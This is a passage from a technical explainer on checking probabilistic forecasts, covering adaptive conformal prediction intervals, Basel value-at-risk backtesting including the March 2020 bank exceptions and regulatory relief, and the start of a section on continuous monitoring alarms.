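The same UK study also trained a neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions had good overall calibration and nearly the same CRPS, but their tails ranged from reasonably well calibrated to severely wrong. Adding the threshold-weighted score reduced the average tail miscalibration by 49% and made the versions more alike. An operator who retrains a neural network every week could therefore replace a sound model with one that has a faulty tail, and the usual scores would barely change. The operator should repeat the tail checks on a long archive of past forecasts after each retraining, because it can't wait for new extremes to reveal the fault.

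## Prediction intervals that adjust to their own misses

A correction fitted to past forecasts becomes much less useful when conditions change. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the size of past forecast errors, and its adaptive versions update the width after every outcome. Both the standard and adaptive versions work with any forecasting model, even one that produces only point forecasts.

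### Split conformal prediction

The operator divides its past data in two, fits the model on one part and uses it to forecast the other, called the calibration set. Suppose the calibration set has 19 days and the absolute forecast errors, sorted by size in MW, are

12, 25, 38, 50, 65, 80, 90, 105, 120, 135, 150, 170, 185, 205, 230, 255, 290, 330, 390.

With n errors and an allowed miss rate α, the interval's half-width is the error ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For a 90% interval based on 19 errors, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 330 MW. If tomorrow's forecast is 10,000 MW, the interval runs from 9,670 to 10,330 MW. This is almost the same as the earlier interval of plus or minus 329 MW, which assumed a normal distribution with a known standard deviation.

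Split conformal prediction needs neither assumption. If tomorrow's error is interchangeable with 19 past errors, its size is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The interval contains the outcome if the new error takes one of the lowest 18 places, and the probability of that is 18/20 = 90%. With fewer than nine past errors, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so the 90% interval has to be infinite. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past errors to be finite.

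The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, stresses that the miss rate for any one set can be well above the target. With only 19 errors in the calibration set, there is about an 8% chance that the interval will cover less than 80% of future outcomes.

Statisticians call errors exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Errors in time series often are not exchangeable. After the data centres open, new errors tend to be larger than old ones, and the operator's interval covers only about 86% of outcomes. Adding each new error to the calibration set helps only slowly. If the set held a year of errors when the data centres opened, more than 90% of it would still predate them a month later.

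### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the allowed miss rate after every outcome. Their method, usually shortened to ACI, uses the rule

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where aₜ is the allowed miss rate used for forecast t, α is the target, and mₜ is 1 if the outcome was a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how strongly the method reacts. A miss lowers the allowed rate and so widens the next interval, while a covered outcome narrows it slightly. With a 10% target, nine covered outcomes cancel one miss.

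Suppose the invented operator has a long calibration record and starts with an allowed miss rate of 10%. With a step of 0.005, one miss lowers the rate to 9.55% and widens the interval from ±329 MW to ±333 MW. With a step of 0.05, the same miss lowers the rate to 5.5% and widens the interval to ±384 MW. A second consecutive miss then lowers the rate to 1% and widens the interval to ±515 MW. A third lowers the rate below zero, and the interval becomes infinite.

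The long-run miss rate reaches its target however the data behave, and the proof is short. Adding up the updates over n forecasts cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

aₙ₊₁ = a₁ + γ(nα − number of misses).

Rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (a₁ − aₙ₊₁) / (γn).

The allowed rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it is below 0, the interval is infinite and must contain the outcome, so the next update raises the rate. If it is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

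|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γn).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof makes no assumption about the data or the quality of the model.

The bound can be very loose over a realistic period. With a 10% target and 400 forecasts, it is 0.905/2, or about 45 percentage points, for a step of 0.005, and 0.95/20, or about 5 points, for a step of 0.05. The 45-point figure makes the small step look worse than it is, because it applies to having too few misses, and the miss rate can't fall more than 10 points below a 10% target. Fang gives a separate bound for too many misses, (α + γ)/(γn), which is 5.25 points for the small step and 0.75 points for the large one. The miss rate therefore can't exceed 15.25% with the small step or 10.75% with the large one.

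A large step gives the tighter bound but makes the intervals swing widely. Gibbs and Candès derive a best step that grows with the square root of how fast conditions are changing, but the operator doesn't know how fast that is. They used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the allowed rate fairly stable while still letting it adapt.

They tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 US stocks, refitting a standard financial model on the previous 1,250 trading days. Intervals with a fixed allowed miss rate clearly failed at times for four of the stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, they did not cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. For all 12 stocks, ACI's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, differed from 90% by only about as much as would be expected by chance.

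ACI can restore coverage without restoring the operator's reserve. If the operator applies it after the data centres open and keeps the old calibration errors, the interval has to widen from 329 to 368 MW on either side to cover 90% of outcomes again, which means an allowed rate of 6.6%. A simplified calculation by Gibbs and Candès, which ignores random variation, implies that the adjustment would be half complete after about 112 days with a step of 0.005, or 11 days with 0.05.

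Even after coverage returns to 90%, demand would exceed the top of the interval on 9% of days instead of 5%, because the forecasts are still 100 MW too low and nearly all the misses are on that side. An operator that sizes its reserve from the upper limit should apply the rule to that limit alone, with a target of demand exceeding it on 5% of days.

### What the long-run guarantee allows

Infinite intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would satisfy ACI's guarantee of 90% coverage, but they would be useless. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it concerns only average coverage over the whole sequence.

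ACI can show a milder version of this problem. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) discuss a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that ACI may achieve good coverage only by reacting to its past mistakes. Its intervals could alternate between much too wide and much too narrow, and coverage would still be right on average. The guarantee also doesn't ensure calibration under specific conditions, so coverage can be too high on mild days and too low on cold ones.

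No method can close this gap completely without assumptions about how conditions change. Fang proves that for any method that always issues finite intervals, some unexpected change would make one of them almost certain to miss. This is because the method has to fix the interval before the outcome is known, and the change can move the outcome arbitrarily far away.

### The next outcome and the finished period

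A trader bidding for tomorrow's electricity needs an interval with a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's price, while an auditor reviewing the last quarter checks whether 10% of outcomes fell outside their intervals. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, shows that these two goals can require different methods. If intervals have a 99% chance of covering the outcome in the first half of a quarter and an 81% chance in the second, the quarter's expected miss rate is 10%, but a trader relying on them in the second half faces a 19% risk of a miss, nearly twice what was intended.

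ACI suits the auditor better. Li simulated a series whose average suddenly rose by two standard deviations of its noise. Over the 5,000 forecasts after the break, ACI's miss rate was within a tenth of a percentage point of its target. But the probability that its next interval would contain the outcome differed from 90% by an average of 7.8 percentage points, because the width changed after each outcome. Li used a large step, so each miss widened the interval by 0.9 standard deviations on either side. A smaller step would have reduced the swings but slowed the recovery after the break.

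Li also studied real changes with dates announced in advance. On 1 October 2021, Australia's main electricity market began settling payments for every five-minute period. Li forecast the daily average price in New South Wales with a model trained before the change. A 90% interval based on earlier errors and then held fixed contained the actual price on only 206 of the next 400 days (51.5%). Over the same days, AgACI, a variant of ACI, had a miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the intended 10%.

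The new settlement rule probably wasn't the main cause of the fixed interval's failure. Li took each method's interval width on the 50th day after the change and checked it against the errors from then on. Even the best width would have covered only about 45% of the remaining days, although the methods had already used 49 days of errors under the new rule, so the errors must have grown again later. A likely reason is the energy crisis of mid-2022, when prices soared and AEMO suspended the market for more than a week.

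### Restarting at an announced date

An operator who knows when a change happened can discard all errors from before it and calculate a new interval from those that follow. Li proves that if the new errors are independent, the expected gap between the next interval's coverage and 90% shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so four times as many errors halve the gap. No method given the date of the change can improve on this rate in the worst case.

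In a simulated break of five standard deviations, this restart had an average gap of 3.5 percentage points at the 50th forecast. The best of five adaptive methods that didn't use the date had a gap of 5.2 points, and ordinary ACI's was 8.1. With 49 errors, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3.4 points, so the restart did almost as well as it could. But when no break occurred, the restart had a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the adaptive variant DtACI, because it had discarded useful data.

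Li's other restart keeps ACI running. On the announced date, it resets the width using all the errors so far and then takes larger steps for a while. In the simulations with a break, this cut the gap between the miss rate and its target by 60–75% over the first 50 forecasts.

The benefits were much harder to find in real data. Li examined nine announced changes, including new price caps and market rules in Texas, Australia and the PJM region, and one US interest-rate decision. After four, the fixed 90% interval still covered 88–90% of outcomes. After two others, it covered 98–99% because the errors had become smaller. Coverage fell well below 90% after only three: the Australian settlement change, a Texas market reform (77%) and the interest-rate decision (66%).

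Li infers from simulations that restarting ACI gave a detectable gain only at the Australian change. Li estimated how much a restart should help after a break of each size, then compared this with the smallest gain detectable in each real dataset. For Australia, the expected gain was 2.0 points and the smallest detectable gain was 1.0. In direct comparisons on two real series, neither kind of restart clearly beat ordinary ACI. Discarding the old errors at each of 38 US interest-rate decisions gave 86% coverage, compared with 90% for ordinary ACI.

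The hypothetical operator would probably gain nothing from restarting ACI, even if it knew when the data centres would open. The data centres raise the 90% quantile of its absolute errors by 39 MW, or about 0.3 standard deviations of those errors. In Li's simulations, restarting ACI gave no benefit for shifts of up to about 1.06 standard deviations. The operator would do better to correct the bias or retrain the model.

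### Variants of the adaptive rule

Variants such as AgACI and DtACI remove the need to choose a single step size. They run many copies of ACI with different steps and combine their allowed rates, giving more weight to copies that have performed well. DtACI, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in their later paper, measures performance with the pinball loss. After each outcome, it multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly weights respond. It then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all copies, so a copy with a large step can quickly regain influence after a sudden change. AgACI gives old and recent performance similar importance, which works well when conditions change at a steady rate but can make it slow to react to a sudden break.

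SAOCP also combines several copies but starts them at different times, so some have little history from before a change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes adjusting earlier results as new data arrive to shorten the recovery after a change.

Conformal PID uses the method of controllers that keep industrial processes at a set temperature or pressure. It changes the interval's width directly, based on both the latest miss and how far the total number of misses has exceeded the expected number. Tracking this excess corrects a persistent shortfall in coverage that reacting to single misses might not fix.

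Li compared these methods on daily electricity prices in Texas for the 117 days after the market reform of December 2025. All the intervals had 90% nominal coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width, dollars per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, adding each new error | 84% | 46 |
| ACI | 90% | 60 |
| SAOCP | 89% | 65 |
| DtACI | 92% | 67 |
| Conformal PID | 91% | 82 |
| AgACI | 93% | 102 |

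With so few days, the variants' coverage did not differ clearly from ACI's, but their intervals were 7–69% wider. Li did not tune every method equally, so the table is weak evidence about which variant is best. It does show that a good miss rate can come with much wider intervals, since AgACI's were more than twice as wide as those of split conformal prediction.

Fang (November 2026) addresses another weakness of ACI. Its guarantee covers only observed misses, and the underlying risk may have been higher. The guarantee also allows extra misses before the method adapts. Fang's version adds a statistical safety margin to the number of misses before updating the allowed rate, and keeps a further buffer in reserve. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the average risk of a miss since monitoring began then stays below the target at every moment, whatever changes occur. This suits operators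 who may stop and review the forecasts at any time.

Fang tested the method in 500 simulations of 10,000 forecasts, each with two sudden changes and a target miss rate of 5%. In a typical run, the average risk since the start peaked at 7.9% for split conformal prediction, 5.9% for ACI and 3.9% for the new method. Before the first change, the new method's finite intervals were about 7% wider than ACI's, and 16% of its intervals were infinite. At these settings, its formula gives no finite interval for roughly the first 310 forecasts, which is 13 days of hourly forecasts or ten months of daily ones.

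Average coverage since the start can also hide a recent failure. Fang therefore tried to guarantee average coverage over the latest 500 forecasts, but the method then issued infinite intervals 96% of the time. For a fixed-length window, a useful guarantee of this kind is possible only over a limited monitoring period.

### Intervals from similar past cases

The basic versions of split conformal prediction and ACI treat all errors in the calibration set alike, so a calm day gets much the same interval as a stormy one. RareCP, a method by Heurich and colleagues, instead bases each interval on the errors from similar past cases. It stores the recent history before each past forecast along with the signed error that followed. For a new forecast, it finds the most similar histories, gives the closest ones more weight, and uses the lower and upper quantiles of their errors to set the ends of the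 interval. RareCP combines the results of several separately trained components that do this search, then uses ACI to adjust the allowed miss rate.

Heurich and colleagues compared methods mainly by the Winkler score, for which lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. Across ten datasets, RareCP improved the average score by 23.6% over split conformal prediction. Most of the gain came from learning which past cases were similar, and ACI contributed only about one percentage point.

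Many pretrained models already produce quantiles whose spread varies with conditions. The table compares one-step-ahead 80% intervals from TiRex's own quantiles with conformal intervals around its point forecasts. Scores and widths are in standard deviations of each series. The 22 datasets include the first ten.

| Interval method | Score, 10 datasets | Width | Coverage | Score, 22 datasets | Width | Coverage |
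|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.72 | 0.36 | 79% | 1.09 | 0.48 | 77% |
| ACI | 0.69 | 0.38 | 80% | 1.06 | 0.53 | 80% |
| RareCP | 0.61 | 0.38 | 80% | 1.01 | 0.48 | 75% |
| TiRex's own quantiles | 0.59 | 0.39 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 80% |

On the ten datasets, ACI and TiRex had the same coverage and nearly the same average width, but TiRex scored 14% better. Its intervals were wide at more suitable times, so its misses were smaller. RareCP almost matched TiRex's score. With another model, TimesFM, RareCP scored slightly better than the model's own quantiles (0.62 against 0.66).

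On the 22 datasets, the models' own quantiles clearly outperformed RareCP, whose coverage fell to 75%. Heurich and colleagues had chosen RareCP's settings on the first ten datasets and did not adjust them for the rest. RareCP also used the same data to learn which cases were similar and to set the intervals, so the usual conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply. RareCP is more useful for models that produce only point forecasts. With ARIMA, a classical statistical model, it scored 0.68 on the ten datasets, while ACI scored 0.84.

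An operator can also combine the two approaches by applying ACI to a model's own interval. If the interval runs from L to U and the outcome is y, the calibration score is

s = max(L − y, y − U),

which is positive for a miss and negative for a covered outcome. The operator adds the appropriate quantile of past scores to both ends, so the interval still varies with conditions. For example, if the model's interval is 9,671 to 10,329 MW and demand reaches 10,400 MW, the score is 71 MW.

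*SPLICE* (Zinflou, 2026), a study from the research institute of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, used this combination to fill 91-day gaps in electricity records. Zinflou created the gaps by hiding known values, which could then be used to check the intervals. ACI covered 93–95% of the hidden values against a target of 95%, while a fixed correction fell short of the target by up to 7.5 percentage points. After a real meter failure, ACI would be unable to update until someone recovered the missing readings.

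## Counting misses in bank risk forecasts

Adaptive intervals widen automatically after a miss. In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a similar mechanism that requires a bank to hold more capital if its trading losses exceed its forecasts too often. Banking therefore has a long record of forecast checks with automatic consequences.

### The daily comparison

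Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile forecast of the loss on a trading portfolio. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than that on one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, which is about a year.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's loss with that day's VaR and counts the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger, over the latest 250 days. It keeps separate counts for the hypothetical loss, which is what the previous evening's portfolio would have lost at the day's prices, and the actual loss, which also reflects trading during the day. The higher count applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing the records of a bad day.

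The Federal Reserve study *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the current US rule uses only the hypothetical loss. A bank can therefore have an exception on a day when it made money overall.

US capital requirements use a ten-day VaR, but the test uses a one-day VaR. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that large banks change their portfolios so much over several days that comparing a ten-day forecast with the outcome would mean little.

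### Zones and capital

The number of exceptions puts a bank in a green, amber or red zone, which determines a multiplier for its capital requirement. The US multiplier applies to the sum of VaR and stressed VaR, which is VaR calculated with data from an especially turbulent period such as 2008. The newer Basel multiplier applies to a different measure of risk, so only the percentage increases are comparable.

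| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | US multiplier | Basel multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose a US bank's VaR and stressed VaR add up to $1 billion. With four exceptions, this part of its capital requirement is $3 billion. A fifth exception raises it to $3.4 billion, even if the loss was only a dollar above VaR. In the red zone, the supervisor can also bar the bank from using the model.

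The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a faulty model back to a 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. For a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is 2.326 standard deviations from the mean and the 98% quantile is 2.054, so the bank has to multiply its VaR by 2.326/2.054 ≈ 1.13. Raising the multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40 is an increase by about the same factor.

The Basel Committee writes that concern about fat tails (more frequent extreme losses than a normal distribution implies) was important in choosing the increases. Yet every increase is within about 1% of what the normal distribution gives. For a fat-tailed distribution such as Student's t with four degrees of freedom, the correction for five exceptions would be about 25% instead of 13%.

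### How often the count is wrong

If exceptions are independent and a model's true exception rate is p, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and the probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%. The remaining 10.8% is the chance that a correct model ends up outside the green zone. With p = 0.02, the probability of four or fewer is 43.9%, so a model with twice the intended exception rate often stays in the green zone.

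The table gives the Basel Committee's error rates for three possible thresholds.

| Reject the model at | Correct 99% model rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so the Basel Committee chose three zones. Ten or more exceptions almost certainly mean the model is faulty. With five to nine, the supervisor should ask the bank for more information before judging the model, although the bank's capital requirement normally rises in the meantime.

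The 10.8% applies to a single period of 250 days. Over ten separate years, a correct model has about a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. (Tests designed for continuous monitoring control this cumulative risk.)

Counting exceptions is also a slow way to detect a modest, steady fault. The invented grid operator's 99% quantile is 465 MW above its forecast. After the data centres open, demand exceeds that quantile on 3.4% of days instead of 1%. If the count starts at zero, the fifth exception would come after about 147 days on average. The test of the mean error had a 78% chance of detecting the same fault within 30 days.

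### Tests of the count and of clustering

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that compares the observed exception rate with the intended one. With x exceptions in N days and an intended rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [x ln(x / Np) + (N − x) ln((N − x) / (N − Np))].

The test statistic is zero if the number of exceptions is exactly Np and grows as the count moves above or below that. Values above 3.84 fail at the 5% level, as in the Ljung-Box test of a single lag. For a 99% VaR and 250 days, five exceptions give 1.96 and six give 3.56, which both pass, while seven give 5.50 and fail.

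A year with no exceptions also fails the test, with a statistic of 5.03, because it suggests that VaR is too high. A correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test wrongly rejects it in 9.5% of years, almost double the nominal 5%. The test would reject a model with 98% coverage in only 24% of years.

The result of Kupiec's test does not depend on when the exceptions occurred. Four exceptions in a year pass easily, with a statistic of 0.77, even if they fell on four consecutive days. A bank has good reason to worry about such a run, since losses on successive days can use up its capital before it can raise more.

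The economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a test for this in 1998. It sorts each pair of consecutive days into four groups, according to whether the first day had an exception and whether the second did. It then compares the observed number of pairs in each group, O, with the number expected if exceptions were independent, E:

LR = 2 × Σ O ln(O / E).

The 5% limit is again 3.84. Four exceptions on consecutive days produce three pairs in which one exception directly follows another, compared with about 0.06 expected if exceptions were independent. The statistic is 23.5, so the model clearly fails the test. But if the same four exceptions fall on alternate days, no exception directly follows another, and the statistic is only 0.13. A model could therefore have four exceptions in seven trading days and pass both tests. A test that looked back ten days instead of one would reveal the cluster.

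Christoffersen's test doesn't check the overall rate, so a model with far too many exceptions can pass if they are scattered at random. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test, which rejects the model if the sum exceeds 5.99.

Neither test accounts for the size of a loss. *VAR breaches trip up Citi, CS USA and two others in Q3*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, describes one exception each at Citi, Credit Suisse USA and Comerica, all with losses more than twice VaR. Huntington Bancshares had three exceptions in the same quarter, at least two of them much smaller relative to VaR. The capital rule counted three exceptions against Huntington and one against each of the other three banks.

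The Basel rules partly make up for the scarcity of exceptions with a second check, which uses all 250 days. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profits and losses calculated by its risk model with those from the system its traders use. A desk fails if the rank correlation between the two is below 0.7, or if their distributions differ too much. This check can reveal that the model is missing an important source of risk before that risk causes a large loss, but it doesn't test whether the model's probabilities are right.

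### The exceptions of March 2020

Abboud and colleagues studied confidential data from 25 US banks, nine of them systemically important. In the first quarter of 2020, those nine had 57 exceptions, an average of 6.3 each. A correct 99% model would average about 0.6 per bank over the quarter's 62 trading days. Most of the exceptions came in March, as COVID-19 spread and markets crashed. Losses on corporate credit contributed to 50 of the 57, and losses from interest rates contributed to 32.

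To find out whether better models would have coped, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard ones on a simple portfolio of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds in equal parts. One kind, historical simulation, takes VaR from the distribution of returns over the previous year. The other, GARCH, forecasts the next day's variance from the latest market move:

next variance = ω + α × (latest surprise)² + β × latest variance,

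where ω, α and β are parameters estimated from past returns. A large α makes VaR rise sharply after a shock.

| Model | Exceptions, January–March 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters updated every two weeks | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed in 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed in 2019, data a week late | 11 |

Updating the parameters reduced the exceptions from nine to six, and updating every two weeks worked as well as updating daily. The model with fixed parameters still used each day's returns, so its VaR also rose during the crash, but by too little. Updating prevented only one exception for each of the three assets separately, so the evidence for its benefit is consistent but limited. Late data added two more exceptions for the mixed portfolio.

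Between 6 and 28 March, the estimate of α rose from 0.29 to 0.39. Suppose daily volatility is 1% and the market then falls by 5%. If the small constant ω is ignored, the earlier parameters give a 99% VaR of about 6.5% for the next day, and the later ones about 7.5%. Abboud and colleagues interpret the rise in α as a structural change in the market. But the second estimate has a standard error of 0.105, about as large as the rise itself, so chance may explain much of the rise.

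### Markets or models

Abboud and colleagues conclude that extraordinary markets, rather than serious flaws in the banks' models, caused the exceptions. They have good evidence that the markets were extraordinary, since the S&P 500 share index fell by 12% on its worst day, twice the threshold for the worst 1% of days in 2007–2009. The banks also averaged 6.3 exceptions, close to the best benchmark's six, although their portfolios were much more complicated.

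The banks' models did about as well as the benchmark, a good standard method, but both badly underestimated the risk. Assuming independence, a correct 99% model would have six or more exceptions in such a quarter less than once in 20,000 quarters.

Caution may also partly explain the banks' score. Abboud and colleagues point out that banks have an incentive to set VaR too high, because an underestimate costs them more than an overestimate. Earlier research they cite found that banks did so before and after the 2008 crisis. An inflated VaR would have reduced the number of exceptions in March 2020 even if the model was no better at detecting a change in risk.

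*Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), by Chris Anderson and Dennis Mawhirter, presents evidence of such a weakness. In data from individual trading desks, exceptions were predicted by both exceptions in the previous ten business days and the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Past exceptions were a better predictor during the crisis than in 2019.

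If VaR had correctly used the available information, neither should have helped. The VIX is public, and each bank knows its own exceptions, so the models were slow to respond to warnings their users already had. The two findings are compatible because no model could have been expected to predict the first shocks, but one that adjusted faster would probably have avoided some of the later exceptions. The benchmark results suggest that the achievable improvement was modest.

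Comparing banks also only partly answers the question. If one bank has many exceptions while others have none, its model is probably the cause. If they all have exceptions at the same time, the cause could be the market or a weakness that their models share. The 2026 US guidance on model risk calls for banks to look for shared weaknesses among their own models, but a single bank can't easily check its competitors' models.

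### Suspending the penalty

US regulators let banks cap their multipliers at the level of 31 December 2019 until the end of September 2020. This avoided a rise of about $3.3 billion in capital requirements, or 9% of the market-risk capital the banks would otherwise have needed. The regulators then investigated the exceptions and permanently excluded all those from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside these dates, which mostly came from month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

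The UK acted similarly. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, published on 30 March 2020, let firms offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing another part of their capital requirement.

The case for suspending the penalty is that it is procyclical, meaning it raises capital requirements when markets are under stress and banks may already have lost capital. VaR rises with volatility. If it doubles and the multiplier goes from 3 to 4, the VaR part of the requirement becomes about 2.7 times as large. Banks can meet a higher requirement by trading and lending less, and if many do so at once, they deepen the crisis. The extra capital also arrives too late to absorb the losses that triggered the increase.

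The large banks were in less danger than their exceptions suggested. At the eight banks for which Abboud and colleagues had the relevant data, profits on new trades more than offset the hypothetical losses on existing positions, so trading was profitable overall. In 2008, however, trading volume had dried up and banks made large trading losses, so regulators could not count on new trades to offset losses in every crisis.

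Suspension makes the test much less useful as a check on extreme risk. The excluded period contained only 16 trading days, but a model with 99% coverage on ordinary days and 70% coverage on those 16 would average about 7.1 exceptions in 250 days. Excluding the 16 days would lower the average to 2.3, the same as for a model with 99% coverage throughout. Banks that expect regulators to disregard exceptions in every market-wide crisis also have less reason to build models that react quickly to one.

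Capping the multiplier was easier to justify than deleting the exceptions. A cap prevents a sudden rise in required capital but keeps the evidence against the model. Regulators could then have phased in the penalty after the crisis for banks whose models had reacted unusually slowly. The exclusion treated every exception in the window alike, although the desk-level evidence suggests that some were avoidable.

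In an extraordinary, system-wide crisis, the Basel rules also let supervisors allow trading desks to keep using models that fail the test, provided the desks take account of the new conditions as quickly as practicable. A failed test then still leads to a correction, but not to the usual penalty. The US relief, as Abboud and colleagues describe it, had no such requirement.

The invented grid operator would have a weaker case for suspending its own rule. Buying more reserve after each miss would be most expensive during a cold snap, when spare generating capacity is scarce. But the operator is also most likely to need the reserve then, and buying it doesn't raise demand.

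### Exceptions since 2020

About three dozen US and foreign-owned banks use VaR models under the US rule. If all their models were correct, the banks would have roughly 21 exceptions per quarter combined. They had 207 in the first quarter of 2020, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that the quarterly total never exceeded seven over the next six quarters.

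The banks' VaR was therefore too high on average in calm markets and far too low in the crash. Counting misses over a calm year can't reveal this, because VaR that is too high produces few or no misses. In the turbulent period from late 2021 to early 2023, the banks' total misses per quarter ranged from 10 to 30, close to what correct models would produce.

Exceptions rose again, to 34, in the second quarter of 2025, when US tariffs unsettled markets. That was the most since early 2020, though only about 1.6 times the number expected from correct models. Banks hold similar positions and tend to have exceptions on the same days, so this total is weaker evidence of widespread faults than the same number of independent exceptions would be.

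This time the penalty took effect, and JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5, the level for six exceptions, as Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports. The bank had lost a combined $188 million on two days, in a quarter when it earned an average of $139 million a day from trading. Bankers blamed the tariff turmoil, much as they had blamed the markets after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR*.

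In the first quarter of 2026, Goldman Sachs had three exceptions, and its multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. Its two exceptions from the tariff turmoil may still have been within the 250-day window. The number of exceptions at US banks then more than doubled in the third quarter, and Bank of America and Goldman both received higher multipliers, according to Buttle (2026) in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*. These cases confirm that the penalty works automatically outside a major crisis, but they don't show whether the banks' models improved as a result.

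### The replacement for value at risk

The newer Basel rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed a chosen quantile. Unlike VaR, it depends on how large the extreme losses are. Banks calculate it only for stressed market conditions, so the requirement should rise less when markets become volatile. However, the model is still tested by counting VaR exceptions, and ten exceptions still raise the multiplier by a third.

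The rules also require an individual trading desk to switch to a standard formula set by regulators if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are lenient, since a correct model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions, respectively. A desk with 12 exceptions at the 99% level could keep its model even though its forecasts covered losses on only about 95% of days.

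US regulators proposed their version on 19 March 2026, in a package announced in the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). Banks would use the standard formula by default. They could use their own models only with supervisory approval and only for desks whose models are sufficiently robust, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. The proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

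Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the central bank to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Until new rules take effect, US banks remain under the VaR rule and its multipliers of 3 to 4. The UK plans to adopt most of its Basel package in January 2027 but has delayed the part on banks' own market-risk models until January 2028, according to *The Basel endgame*, an article by the software company ActiveViam.

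## Alarms that watch a forecast continuously

A correct bank model will probably leave Basel's green zone at least once in ten years. An operator that checks its forecast every day has far more chances of a false alarm. Alarms designed for continuous use have limits that account for these repeated checks, but most of them reduce false alarms by taking longer to detect real problems.

### Why a daily test eventually gives a false alarm

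An ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a sound model 5% of the time, but only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An operator that ran such a test on fresh data every day would average about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of a year without one would be 0.95³⁶⁵, or less than one in 100 million.

Reusing old data slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. The hypothetical operator's check on its last 30 errors, with a limit of 100 MW, wrongly rejects a sound model only 0.6% of the time. If the operator repeats the check daily for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in three. Testing the average of all errors since deployment at a fixed 5% level doesn't help either, because chance will eventually push that average past its limit. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a "fundamental trap"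 for anyone monitoring a deployed model.

An operator can limit false alarms by requiring a long average time between them (the average run length) or by capping the probability of ever having one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes detectors that can meet either requirement, depending on how they weight each possible start date for the fault.

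### Cumulative sums of errors

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. To detect forecasts that are too low, the operator calculates

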